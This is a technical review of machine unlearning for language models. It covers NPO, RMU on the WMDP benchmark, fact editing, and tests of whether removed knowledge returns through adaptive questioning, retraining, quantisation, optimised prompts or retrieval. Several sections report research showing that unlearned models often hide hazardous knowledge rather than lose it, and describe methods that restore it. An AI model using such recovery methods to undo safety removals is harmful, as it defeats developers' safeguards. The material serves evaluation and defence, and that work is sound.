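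SISA suits language models badly. The operator has to split the data before training begins, so the method can't help with a model already trained on unsplit data. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, also object to the storage it requires. Twenty shards of 50 slices mean 1,000 saved sets of weights, or 32 terabytes for a model of 32 gigabytes. Each of the 20 models would have to learn language from a twentieth of the text, and all 20 would have to run for every token of an answer. The estimated savings in retraining also depend on each request concerning one record in one shard. A syndicated newspaper article may appear in several shards, and fifty virology papers scattered at random would affect 18 or 19 of the 20.

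According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee of exact unlearning also requires that deletion requests not depend on models the operator has already released. The baker may well have asked for erasure because the assistant produced the name, which would violate this condition. The paper's fix is to draw the shards independently of one another.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

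Approximate methods start from the finished model and train it a little further. Many of them minimise a sum of two terms,

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where the first term degrades the model on the forget set and the second preserves its performance on a retain set. The number α sets the balance.

The simplest forget term runs training backwards. Ordinary training raises the probability π(y | x) that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x. Gradient ascent lowers it, by minimising

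L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y | x)

This loss does not restrict which weights change, so the update can alter any weight that helped predict the passage, including weights that handle grammar and common words. Adding a retain term to the loss (a combination called gradient difference, or GradDiff) protects the model only on text that resembles the retain set.

Zhang and colleagues describe how gradient ascent fails. In ordinary training, the corrections shrink as the predictions improve, but gradient ascent keeps making updates of about the same size even when the probability of the unwanted answer is already close to zero. The logarithm of that probability can also keep falling without limit. The model soon produces gibberish on every subject.

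Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model first learns all 200 and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors exist nowhere else, researchers can train a reference model that never saw the ones to be forgotten and test statistically whether the unlearned model behaves like it. When the task was to forget 1%, gradient ascent came closest to the reference at its sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. An operator could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that could be used to decide when.

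Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a common technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse answer, which is the text to forget, and compares the current model with the original one, π_ref:

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)

The resulting update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight for each example:

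w = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start, the two models assign the example the same probability, so w is 1. With β = 1, once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, w is about 0.02 and the example has almost no further effect. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic model, the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

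NPO can still alter any weight in the network, but it has the advantage of no longer adjusting them for examples the model has already forgotten. On TOFU, using a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, NPO with a retain term was the only method tested that could make the model forget 10% of the authors convincingly while keeping most of its other abilities. After some tuning, it also worked for 50% and 90%. Strengthening the retain term at first improved both forgetting and retention, presumably because it preserved the form of an answer while the other term removed the content. Strengthening it too far made forgetting worse again.

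After NPO, the model answers questions about a forgotten author fluently but with the wrong details. This counts as good forgetting because a model not trained on the author would do the same. In the company's assistant, however, it could lead the model to name the wrong person as the owner of the bankrupt bakery. Training the model to reply "I don't know" avoids false names, but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also gave that reply to common-knowledge questions.

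### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

The virology papers raise a different problem, because nobody can list every sentence that contributes to a whole area of competence. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) present a test for this kind of knowledge and a method for removing it. The published version of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) breaks down as about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or a precursor to it, and experts removed the sensitive ones. To check that the proxy works, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions private. Models scored about the same on them as on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

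Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. It pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a fixed random direction and holds those for ordinary text where they were:

L_forget = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over ordinary tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

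Here h(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer, h₀(t) is the same activation in the original model, u is a random vector of length 1, and c sets the length of the target vector. Whenever the text is about the hazardous subject, the later layers then receive large, meaningless activations that they can't process properly.

Li and colleagues used biology papers and GitHub documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. All later layers keep their original weights and any facts they hold, which is one reason to ask whether the knowledge can come back.

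The 2024 scores before and after RMU were as follows. Guessing gives a score of 25% on the first three tests. MMLU is a broad exam of general knowledge, and MT-Bench measures conversational ability.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
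| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

None of three older methods tried on Zephyr came close. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, left the biology score at 43.8 and cut MT-Bench to 1.43, which means the model could barely hold a conversation. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

A score of 31% may be too low to be explained by missing knowledge alone. A model that had only lost the facts could still score 46% on biology by picking the longest option, a trick that O'Brien and colleagues found. A model that falls to 31% has probably lost some of its ability to handle such questions at all, as we would expect from scrambled activations.

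### Editing single facts

For one fact, such as the name of a bakery's owner, model editing seems a better fit. It rewrites a small part of the weights so that one association changes. The best-known method, ROME, which Meng and others published in 2022, treats a feed-forward layer (the part of the network that processes each token separately) as a lookup table. A vector k that represents the subject, "the bakery on Mill Street", goes in, and a vector Wk that carries information about the bakery comes out. To change the answer, the editor computes a new output v* and adds one term to the matrix W:

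W′ = W + (v* − Wk)aᵀ, where aᵀk = 1

Multiplying W′ by k now gives v*. The method picks the vector a so that the added term stays small for other subjects. The edit leaves all other matrices in the network unchanged.

Editing replaces a fact, but a removal has no natural replacement, so the company would have to choose a new answer, perhaps "unknown". *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* treats an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old association. An edit tied to the bakery may not affect a question that starts from the baker's name.

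PISCES, a newer method, removes a concept instead of a single association. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. The operator selects the features that belong to the concept, and PISCES edits the matching directions in the feed-forward weights. It doesn't change the attention weights, which control how tokens draw on one another. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it preserved unrelated knowledge better than competing methods and removed slightly more of the target knowledge. But it can't remove knowledge that the autoencoder missed, and although its developers report that it needs little computation, they don't count training the autoencoder.

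Lizzo and Heck also include methods that leave the original weights untouched. One trains an assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its score for each possible next token from the main model's score. This is suppression in the sense used earlier, because anyone who has the main model can run it without the assistant. To suppress the virology papers this way, the company would have to create and store a second model that specialises in them.

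### Which methods lead in 2026

Neither of the 2026 surveys identifies a best method overall. In the January survey, Lizzo and Heck consider plain gradient ascent too unstable for large models and NPO a clear improvement. They find methods that work directly on the weights, including their own, particularly promising.

The September survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, relies on comparisons that run several methods through the same tests. In one, on TOFU, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) beat RMU on a combined score for forgetting, privacy and general usefulness. RMU erased more but did more damage. GradDiff also suppressed the target strongly, but it scored poorly overall because the resulting model differed too visibly from a retrained one, which lowered its privacy score. It moved ahead when privacy was left out of the combined score. The ranking therefore depends on what the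 operator cares about. A privacy measure clearly belongs in the score for the baker but hardly matters for the virology papers.

Methods that update only small add-on matrices save computation. The survey highlights ReGLU, which lowered Zephyr's average score on the biology and cybersecurity questions to 35.1%, an improvement on the 38.1% from a similar method, while keeping at least 95% of the MMLU score. RMU reached a lower average, about 28%, on the same model in another group's tests and kept 97% of the MMLU score, though differences in tuning make such comparisons between papers rough.

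Those tests come from Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*. RMU sends activations to an arbitrary place, whereas their method pulls them towards the nearest activations that the model produces for ordinary text. To see whether this difference matters, they asked each harmless MMLU question twice, once alone and once after a WMDP example, which did not change the correct answer.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP example |
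|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| GradDiff | 27.6 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.8 | 36.2 | 26.2 |
| GradDiff | 29.1 | 53.1 | 34.3 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 44.5 |
| RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

RMU barely reduces Zephyr's accuracy unless a hazardous passage precedes the question, in which case accuracy drops close to chance. On the newer Qwen3 model, RMU lowers the MMLU score by more than 15 points even without such a passage, so the small losses found in 2024 are a poor guide to its effect on a current model. RA² does better on both models, but its inventors ran the comparison, and it still reduces accuracy considerably on topics close to the forgotten subject.

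A variant of Ling and colleagues' method also supports this explanation. When they reversed the direction of the push, the model forgot just as much and kept its MMLU score, but its accuracy after a hazardous passage fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. Training time is hardly an obstacle for any of these methods. On Zephyr, RMU trained for about a minute and a half and RA² for about five minutes.

### Collateral loss and the edge of the forget set

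All these methods have difficulty separating hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge, because the weights that help a model answer a dangerous question about viruses also help it answer questions from an introductory course. Li and colleagues found that RMU preserved general biology and computer science but removed introductory virology and computer security. They had collected texts on neighbouring subjects as a more precise retain set, but RMU worked less well with material that resembled the forget set, because the model relearned what it was supposed to lose. They used Wikipedia instead, which is so general that the loss contains very little information about where harmless virology ends and hazardous virology begins.

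Ling and colleagues asked a model treated with RMU which pigment makes plants green. It answered "chlorophyll" when the question appeared alone, but produced a meaningless string of letters when the question followed an introduction about a biosecurity review. A student who pastes a paragraph on laboratory safety above a homework question could get the same result, and a standard exam of general knowledge would never reveal the problem.

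Gradient ascent does broader damage than RMU. Ling and colleagues measured the log probability that each model assigned to the correct answer on a similar set of harmless questions containing fragments of hazardous text. The average was −3.5 for the original model, −8.3 after RMU, and −436 after gradient ascent, which left the model with practically no chance of giving the correct answer.

A book has an equally blurred edge, since reviews, encyclopaedias and fan sites repeat its plot. Ling and colleagues also ran the Books part of MUSE, a benchmark built on the Harry Potter novels, which scores answers by their overlap with the correct ones. The original model scored 59.4 on questions about the books to be forgotten and 66.9 on the material to be kept. A model retrained without the books scored 29.2 and 69.1, so proper removal cost nothing on the retained material. The approximate methods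 did worse on it:

- gradient ascent with a retain term: 21.9 on the forgotten books, 37.2 on the retained material
- NPO with a retain term: 25.0 and 44.6
- RMU: 26.9 and 53.2
- RA²: 26.6 and 55.4

All four methods reduced knowledge of the books below the retrained model's level, but they also lost at least 11 points on the material they should have retained. Subtracting a "task vector", the difference between the weights before and after training on the unwanted text, removed too little. The resulting model scored 64.7 on the retained material but still scored 52.4 on the books.

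TOFU hides much of this problem because its invented authors appear in no other text and its forget set is complete by design. Real requests seldom come with a complete forget set. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* calls constructing forget and retain sets a bottleneck for evaluation, since a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed to the knowledge. It also cites work in which a few tokens accounted for most of the apparent forgetting, and work in which a narrow removal made a model misbehave more generally.

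The company can draw the boundary of the removal more carefully by writing its own test questions about topics just outside it, such as other bankruptcies on Mill Street, the plots of the publisher's other books, and first-year virology. It should ask them with and without material from the forget set in the prompt. It will also need to repeat the tests after each erasure request, because each removal changes the same weights again. According to the survey, repeated removals can gradually weaken the model's other abilities and restore knowledge that an earlier removal had suppressed.

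## How well unlearning holds up when tested

A low test score after unlearning can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or only that it no longer produces it when asked those questions. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) criticises WMDP and similar benchmarks for asking only direct, isolated questions, which cannot distinguish the two cases. Other researchers have questioned unlearned models more persistently, retrained them a little, compressed them and examined their neurons. Much of the knowledge usually came back, though researchers disagree about how much of it came from the tests.

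### TOFU and the forget-quality score

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), the dataset on which Zhang and colleagues tested NPO, has 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Its standard forget sets cover 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). Questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts measure what the model keeps.

The benchmark's main score, forget quality, measures how closely the unlearned model resembles a reference model that never saw the forgotten authors. For each question, the tester computes a truth ratio:

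R = average over wrong answers of P(wrong)^(1/length) / P(right, reworded)^(1/length)

The exponent converts the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. If a model gives the tokens of the right answer an average probability of 0.6 and those of the wrong answers 0.3, R is 0.5. R is low for a model with knowledge of the author and nearer 1 for one without it.

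A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' R values. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of values came from the same distribution. The best possible score is 1, and researchers usually treat a score below 0.05 as a failure.

A high score is easy to get with few questions. On the 40-question set, a score of 0.919 means the largest gap was 5 questions in 40, and a largest gap of 12 in 40 would still pass, with a score of 0.054.

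### Six methods under adaptive questioning

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on six unlearning methods. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 authors and applied each method to that model. Four methods change the weights: NPO, its variant SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which penalises the right answer and rewards plausible alternatives. The other two leave the weights unchanged and add to the prompt instead. SPUL adds trained vectors, and ICUL adds worked examples.

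| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Leak rate under adaptive questioning, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | – |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | – |

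Much of the drop between the bottom two rows comes from testing on more questions, which makes a mismatch easier to detect. Gupta and colleagues interpret the drop as a collapse when the forget set grows, but SPUL's 0.266 on 40 questions corresponds to a largest gap of 22.5 percentage points, and its 0.001 on 400 questions to a gap of only about 14. The mismatch is still real, since NPO's gap on the same 400 questions was under 4 points. SPUL also cut the score for retained knowledge to 0.23, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the methods that change the weights. The accuracy measure that SPUL's developers use barely reflected these problems, moving only from 64.1% to 59.5%.

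The team left SPUL and ICUL out of the adaptive questioning because they had already done badly on ordinary questions. For the other four methods, a second model asked each of the 40 questions in eight ways and adapted its approach when an attempt failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it disclosed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Unlearning lowered the leak rate by 3 to 15 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions had the lowest leak rates, at 45% to 70%.

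Some of the leaks are unmistakable. The AltPO model named the Prix Goncourt as an invented author's prize, and the NPO model reproduced a whole sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. Gupta and colleagues' showcase example is less convincing. The SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which could be guessed from the surname. A model that had never learned about these authors would also make some guesses that count as leaks, so the unlearned models need to be compared with such a model. Comparing them with the original model doesn't show how much more they leak than guessing alone would produce.

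The judge model is another source of doubt. Its scores closely tracked word overlap with the correct answers (r = 0.924), but a human reader who checked ten replies agreed with only seven of its verdicts. The judge gave 0.739 to a reply that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, though in TOFU they are a florist and a game developer. It also counted a reply about computer programming from the RMU model as a leak, with a score of 0.213. Replies like this, just above the threshold, could have inflated RMU's rate in particular. The judge also missed a correct disclosure, which it scored at 0.190.

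Simply translating the questions revealed far less. Across seven languages, 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) overlapped enough with the correct answer to count. The rate was 10% in German for all four methods and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The zeros may reflect the small model's limited ability in those languages as much as successful forgetting.

Microsoft Research's blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) distinguishes information that looks forgotten from information that resists recovery. The experiment supports that distinction well, but the exact rates are less reliable because they come from one small model and two fictitious people.

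### Retraining on some facts to see whether others return

A question that fails to draw out a fact leaves open whether the fact is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the weights after a complete removal should be no different, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

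I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure, Y the answer, and I the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test that approximates it. Suppose the company had made its model unlearn the owners of a hundred bankrupt shops. A tester retrains the model on some of those names and then asks about the others, including the baker. Learning who owned the shoe shop gives no clue to who owned the bakery, so if the model produces the baker's name, the name must still have been in its weights, and the retraining has only undone a general tendency to withhold such names. If the name had been removed, the model could only guess.

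An ordinary relearning test can't show whether a model still held the knowledge it was supposed to lose. When a model regains a skill after training on the removed material, it may have retained the material or learned it again from scratch. Counting the training steps doesn't resolve this, because nobody knows how many steps learning from scratch should take.

Deeb and Roger ran their test mainly on Llama 3 8B, after unlearning with GradDiff, RMU or training on wrong answers. They used three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. The result is a ratio:

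recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both models get the same extra training, so any general improvement in answering such questions should largely cancel out. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three sets. If the original model scored 80%, for example, the unlearned one would score at least 70%. The ratio slightly overstates recovery, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy, or a recovery rate of 31% in this example, but 88% is far above that.

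Stronger unlearning made little difference. On the event years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, and they could still recover the held-out facts. They also recovered knowledge from a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to resist retraining.

Recovering a fact shows that it was hidden, but failing to recover it doesn't prove that it is gone, because a method could in principle hide each fact in a different part of the network. Deeb and Roger built a model that had to withhold some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test can detect at least one fairly selective form of hiding. The test can't assess a general skill, because the components of a skill are not independent facts. That limits its use for the virology papers,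 where the reviewer cares about overall competence.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The model scored 64.4% before unlearning, 29.9% after unlearning with RMU, and 61.6% after light retraining on unrelated material.

### Knowledge that remains visible inside the model

Some unlearned models still show the knowledge without any retraining. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined public models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the hazardous knowledge. The figures come from a Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). When a model has to choose a letter from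 A to D, some of the 23 models score close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The neurons suggest that this happens in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the later computation. This fits Ling and colleagues' finding that RMU models fail harmless questions after a hazardous passage. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the model suppresses it just before the output. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers the model's top choice again.

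### Quantisation

Unlearned knowledge can also return without anyone trying to recover it. Operators often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer possible values so that it fits on cheaper hardware. At 4 bits per weight, each weight has only 16 possible values, and a model of 8 billion weights shrinks from 32 gigabytes to about 4. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that this can restore knowledge that seemed to have been removed. With unlearning methods that also protect other knowledge, models retained an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

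*QUAIL* (2026) explains why. Rounding divides the range of the weights into steps of size

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

where N is the number of bits. If the weights run from −0.1 to 0.1, Δ is 0.0125 at 4 bits. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid collateral loss. A change of 0.001 covers only 8% of a step, so about 92% of the weights changed by that amount would round to the same value as before. At 8 bits, Δ is 0.0008, and nearly all the changes would survive.

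The obvious fix is to make larger changes. The 2024 paper proposed a high learning rate confined to the weights that matter most for the forget set, to limit damage elsewhere. More recent results show that the problem is at least partly avoidable. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its own method, MASC, at 4 bits on MUSE. On news articles, the score for knowledge of the forgotten text rose from 19.4 to 28.8, and the score for word-for-word reproduction rose from 1.1 to 5.8. On the Harry Potter books, neither score rose, and the knowledge score fell from 30.9 to 25.5.

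The company should therefore test the exact version of the model it runs. If it publishes unlearned weights at full precision, it should also test the common quantised versions, because other people will make them within days.

### Whether the tests supply the knowledge

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that much of this evidence is weaker than it appears. Their main objection is that testing can give a model the knowledge the test is supposed to detect. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it had never seen those questions. TOFU must therefore contain regularities that help a model guess, and these alone could explain a rise in accuracy after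 retraining on TOFU.

They make a similar case against optimised prompts, one of the techniques that Łucki and colleagues used. Such a prompt, with 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Storing the correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes roughly 1,430 bits. The prompt has room for that, but this doesn't show that it contains the answers. In a suggestive but not decisive experiment by Feng and colleagues, a prompt optimised on a model that had memorised the test raised another model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The second model had not been through unlearning, and the prompt may partly have helped it use what it already knew.

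Their objection about answer formats is stronger. With an optimised prompt, the RMU model scored 53.9% on the biology questions when the tester compared the probabilities of the four letters, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. A user of the company's assistant would see written answers, and by that measure the prompt recovered almost nothing. Retraining had a similar weakness, particularly for NPO models, which regained their accuracy on letters but much less of it on the text of the answers.

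These objections affect the results above to different degrees:

- Łucki and colleagues' results are the most exposed, since Feng and colleagues re-examined the same model, test questions and type of prompt. Retraining on material outside the forget set may also pass on some relevant knowledge or test-taking skill.
- Deeb and Roger designed their test to rule out reteaching, and checked it with invented birthdays. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% after retraining, not far above the 25% from guessing. No such check is possible for facts that every available model met in pretraining. The format objection also applies, because they scored multiple-choice answers.
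- Gupta and colleagues did no retraining. But their unlearned models still knew 198 other TOFU authors, so the regularities in the dataset could have helped them guess.
- Quantisation adds no facts to a model, and neither does comparing the probabilities of answers, so the charge of reteaching hardly touches either result.

Shone and Dunlap's finding does depend on the format, but in the opposite direction. Their models appeared to lack the knowledge when choosing letters but to have it when the researchers compared full answers. Neither format is reliably stricter, which supports Feng and colleagues' recommendation to report results from several formats. Feng and colleagues also recommend stating how much information a test could have added to the model.

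*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that weak attacks can miss memorised text, while overly strong ones can force a model to generate arbitrary content. Running the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge is a useful control. TOFU makes this possible, but for the baker or the virology papers the company would have to find or train such a model.

### Facts from fine-tuning and facts from pretraining

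The TOFU and MUSE benchmarks make unlearning look better than it is. *SoK* (2025), a survey, points out that both first fine-tune a model on the facts it must later forget, which keeps those facts separate from its earlier knowledge and easier to control.

Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, compared with at least 88% for facts from pretraining. If the original model scored about 90%, a model that had never learned the birthdays would also have a recovery rate of about 35%, so there is no sign that these two methods left anything to recover. RMU's recovery rate stayed high even for the birthdays.

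Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. A model has usually seen a pretraining fact in many documents, in varied wording, and then continued learning related facts for a long time, whereas it learns a fine-tuned fact in one short burst at the end of training. The evidence comes from a single dataset of fine-tuned facts, so the size of the difference could vary considerably.

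The low birthday figures are surprising given the leak rates of 73% and more in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, which also used fine-tuned facts, because retraining usually recovers at least as much as clever questioning does. Different unlearning methods may explain some of the gap. Correct guesses probably also raised the leak rate, since a fictional author's birthplace or literary style is often easier to guess than a random birthday.

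A vendor's high TOFU score gives the company little evidence of how well unlearning works on information about the baker. If the model learned the baker's name in pretraining, the 88% figure is more relevant.

### Making unlearning last through distillation

In distillation, a new model learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applied this to models that had already undergone unlearning with GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt makes a model's outputs on the unwanted subject as uninformative as possible. The new models had the same design as the originals but started from random weights. When retrained on the unwanted skill, they regained it significantly more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning. The slowdown was smaller, though still marked, for RMU on arithmetic, one of the test subjects.

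This works because the new model never had the knowledge in its weights. It learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so a suppressed skill that never shows in them doesn't carry over. Those outputs therefore have to be free of the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap's result matters here because distillation copies probabilities, so a model that still ranks the right answer first may pass that ranking on.

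Distillation also requires training a whole model from scratch, which is much of the work that unlearning is supposed to avoid. But unlike ordinary retraining, it doesn't require the original training data.

A 2026 method called DUET uses distillation with less compute, to train a refusal into a model's weights. It starts with a model that refuses to discuss a subject because of an instruction in its prompt. *DUET* (2026) reports scores on questions about Harry Potter, where lower scores mean better forgetting. When users tried to cancel the instruction, the score of the model that relied on the prompt rose from 4.52 to 37.62, almost back to the original model's 39.99, while the distilled model's rose only from 5.98 to 7.27. This is good evidence that the distilled model resists prompts, but not that it resists retraining, because a refusal trained into the weights can coexist with the knowledge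 it conceals. MASC's results have a similar limit, since they concern quantisation. Before relying on either method for weights that other people can download, the company would need to run a test like Deeb and Roger's on it, using facts from pretraining.

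## What happens when only one layer is cleaned

If the company removes the knowledge perfectly from one layer, what the assistant can still do depends on the other layer. Given the test results, perfect removal from the weights is an optimistic assumption.

| Index | Weights | The baker's name | The publisher's book | The virology papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | Uncleaned | The assistant can read the name or recall it | It can quote retrieved passages and any text it has memorised | It can use the papers and whatever it learned in training |
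| Uncleaned | Cleaned | It reads the name in the article | It quotes retrieved passages | It works from the papers whenever the search returns them |
| Cleaned | Uncleaned | It may recall the name or produce a wrong one | It can reproduce only what it has memorised | It answers from what it learned in training |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | It can repeat the name only if a user supplies it | It can quote only text that a user pastes in | It can use papers that a user supplies, and may work out some of the rest |

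*Agentic Unlearning* compared all four cases by trying to make a medical model with 8 billion weights and 2,000 stored memories forget 100 exam questions. The model answered 89.3% of them correctly with neither layer cleaned, 85.7% with only the memory cleaned, 74.3% with only the weights cleaned, and 73.0% with both cleaned. The gap between the last two figures is smaller than the variation between runs. The model also scored 92.5% on similar questions it had never seen. If unlearning had only removed its knowledge of the 100 questions, it would still have scored near 90% on them, so the 73% score suggests that unlearning suppressed correct answers.

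The paper's idea of "backflow" is more useful to an operator. If an operator deletes the baker's name from an agent's memory but not from its weights, the agent may mention the name in a conversation and then save that conversation, which puts the name back in memory. The name can also move from memory to the weights when an operator trains the model on stored conversations. The proposed method therefore cleans the memory first and then updates the weights.

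### Clean weights and an open index

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even exact unlearning can't stop a model from using removed knowledge. Their paper has no experiments. The argument runs as follows:

1. Capable language models learn from their prompts. A model can often carry out a task that never appeared in its training data if the prompt describes it. Researchers call this in-context learning.
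2. Unlearning changes what the model took from its training data and leaves this ability in place.
3. The best possible result of unlearning is a model that never trained on the material. By definition, no method can improve on that.
4. Such a model can still learn the material from a prompt. Once someone supplies it there, the model behaves as if it had never forgotten.

In symbols, if M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and x a question about the removed subject,

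M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

Only the first premise is open to dispute, and Shumailov and colleagues concede that a description alone isn't enough for every task. But the premise is hard to dispute for retrieval systems, which rely on the model using passages it has never seen. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used abstracts on dual-use biology in this way. Retrieval also requires less knowledge from the user. Shumailov and colleagues imagine an adversary who knows enough to describe the missing concept, but with an uncleaned index, a user only has to ask an ordinary question for the search to retrieve that information.

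How much someone has to supply to restore deleted knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish axioms, the smallest units of knowledge, from theorems, the concepts built out of them. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if a developer deletes "tiger" perfectly, a user can restore it with a one-line definition, because all its parts are still in the model. Deleting "striped" as well would damage "zebra". Wang, Niu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they removed supporting facts about Harry Potter.

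Once the register and the court notice are also gone, the model can't deduce the baker's name, because nothing about bakeries or Mill Street implies it. It can't deduce the book's wording either, although it could piece together much of the plot from reviews. A model that keeps its general biology may work out some of the virology papers' content, and a stronger model will work out more, but neither can recover results that only an experiment could establish unless someone supplies them.

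The argument explicitly covers only content regulation, where a developer wants a model to be unable to do something, and not unlearning for privacy. The company's earlier removal of the baker's name has not failed if a user types the name into a prompt and the model repeats it, but the reviewer's aim has failed if a user pastes in a virology paper and the model explains it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter questions and answers. They admit that filters have limits, since the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another, and a user can split a forbidden question into parts that look innocent.

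Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, attached a memory and a search tool to unlearned models. They applied three unlearning methods to two models of 8 billion weights each, using TOFU's invented authors, and scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. Adding the memory raised the score on forgotten authors for five of the six unlearned models. The most striking case was a Qwen3-8B model unlearned with gradient ascent and a term that keeps its other outputs close to the original model's. Its score on forgotten authors rose from 16.8% alone, the lowest of the three Qwen models, to 36.9% with both memory and search, the highest.

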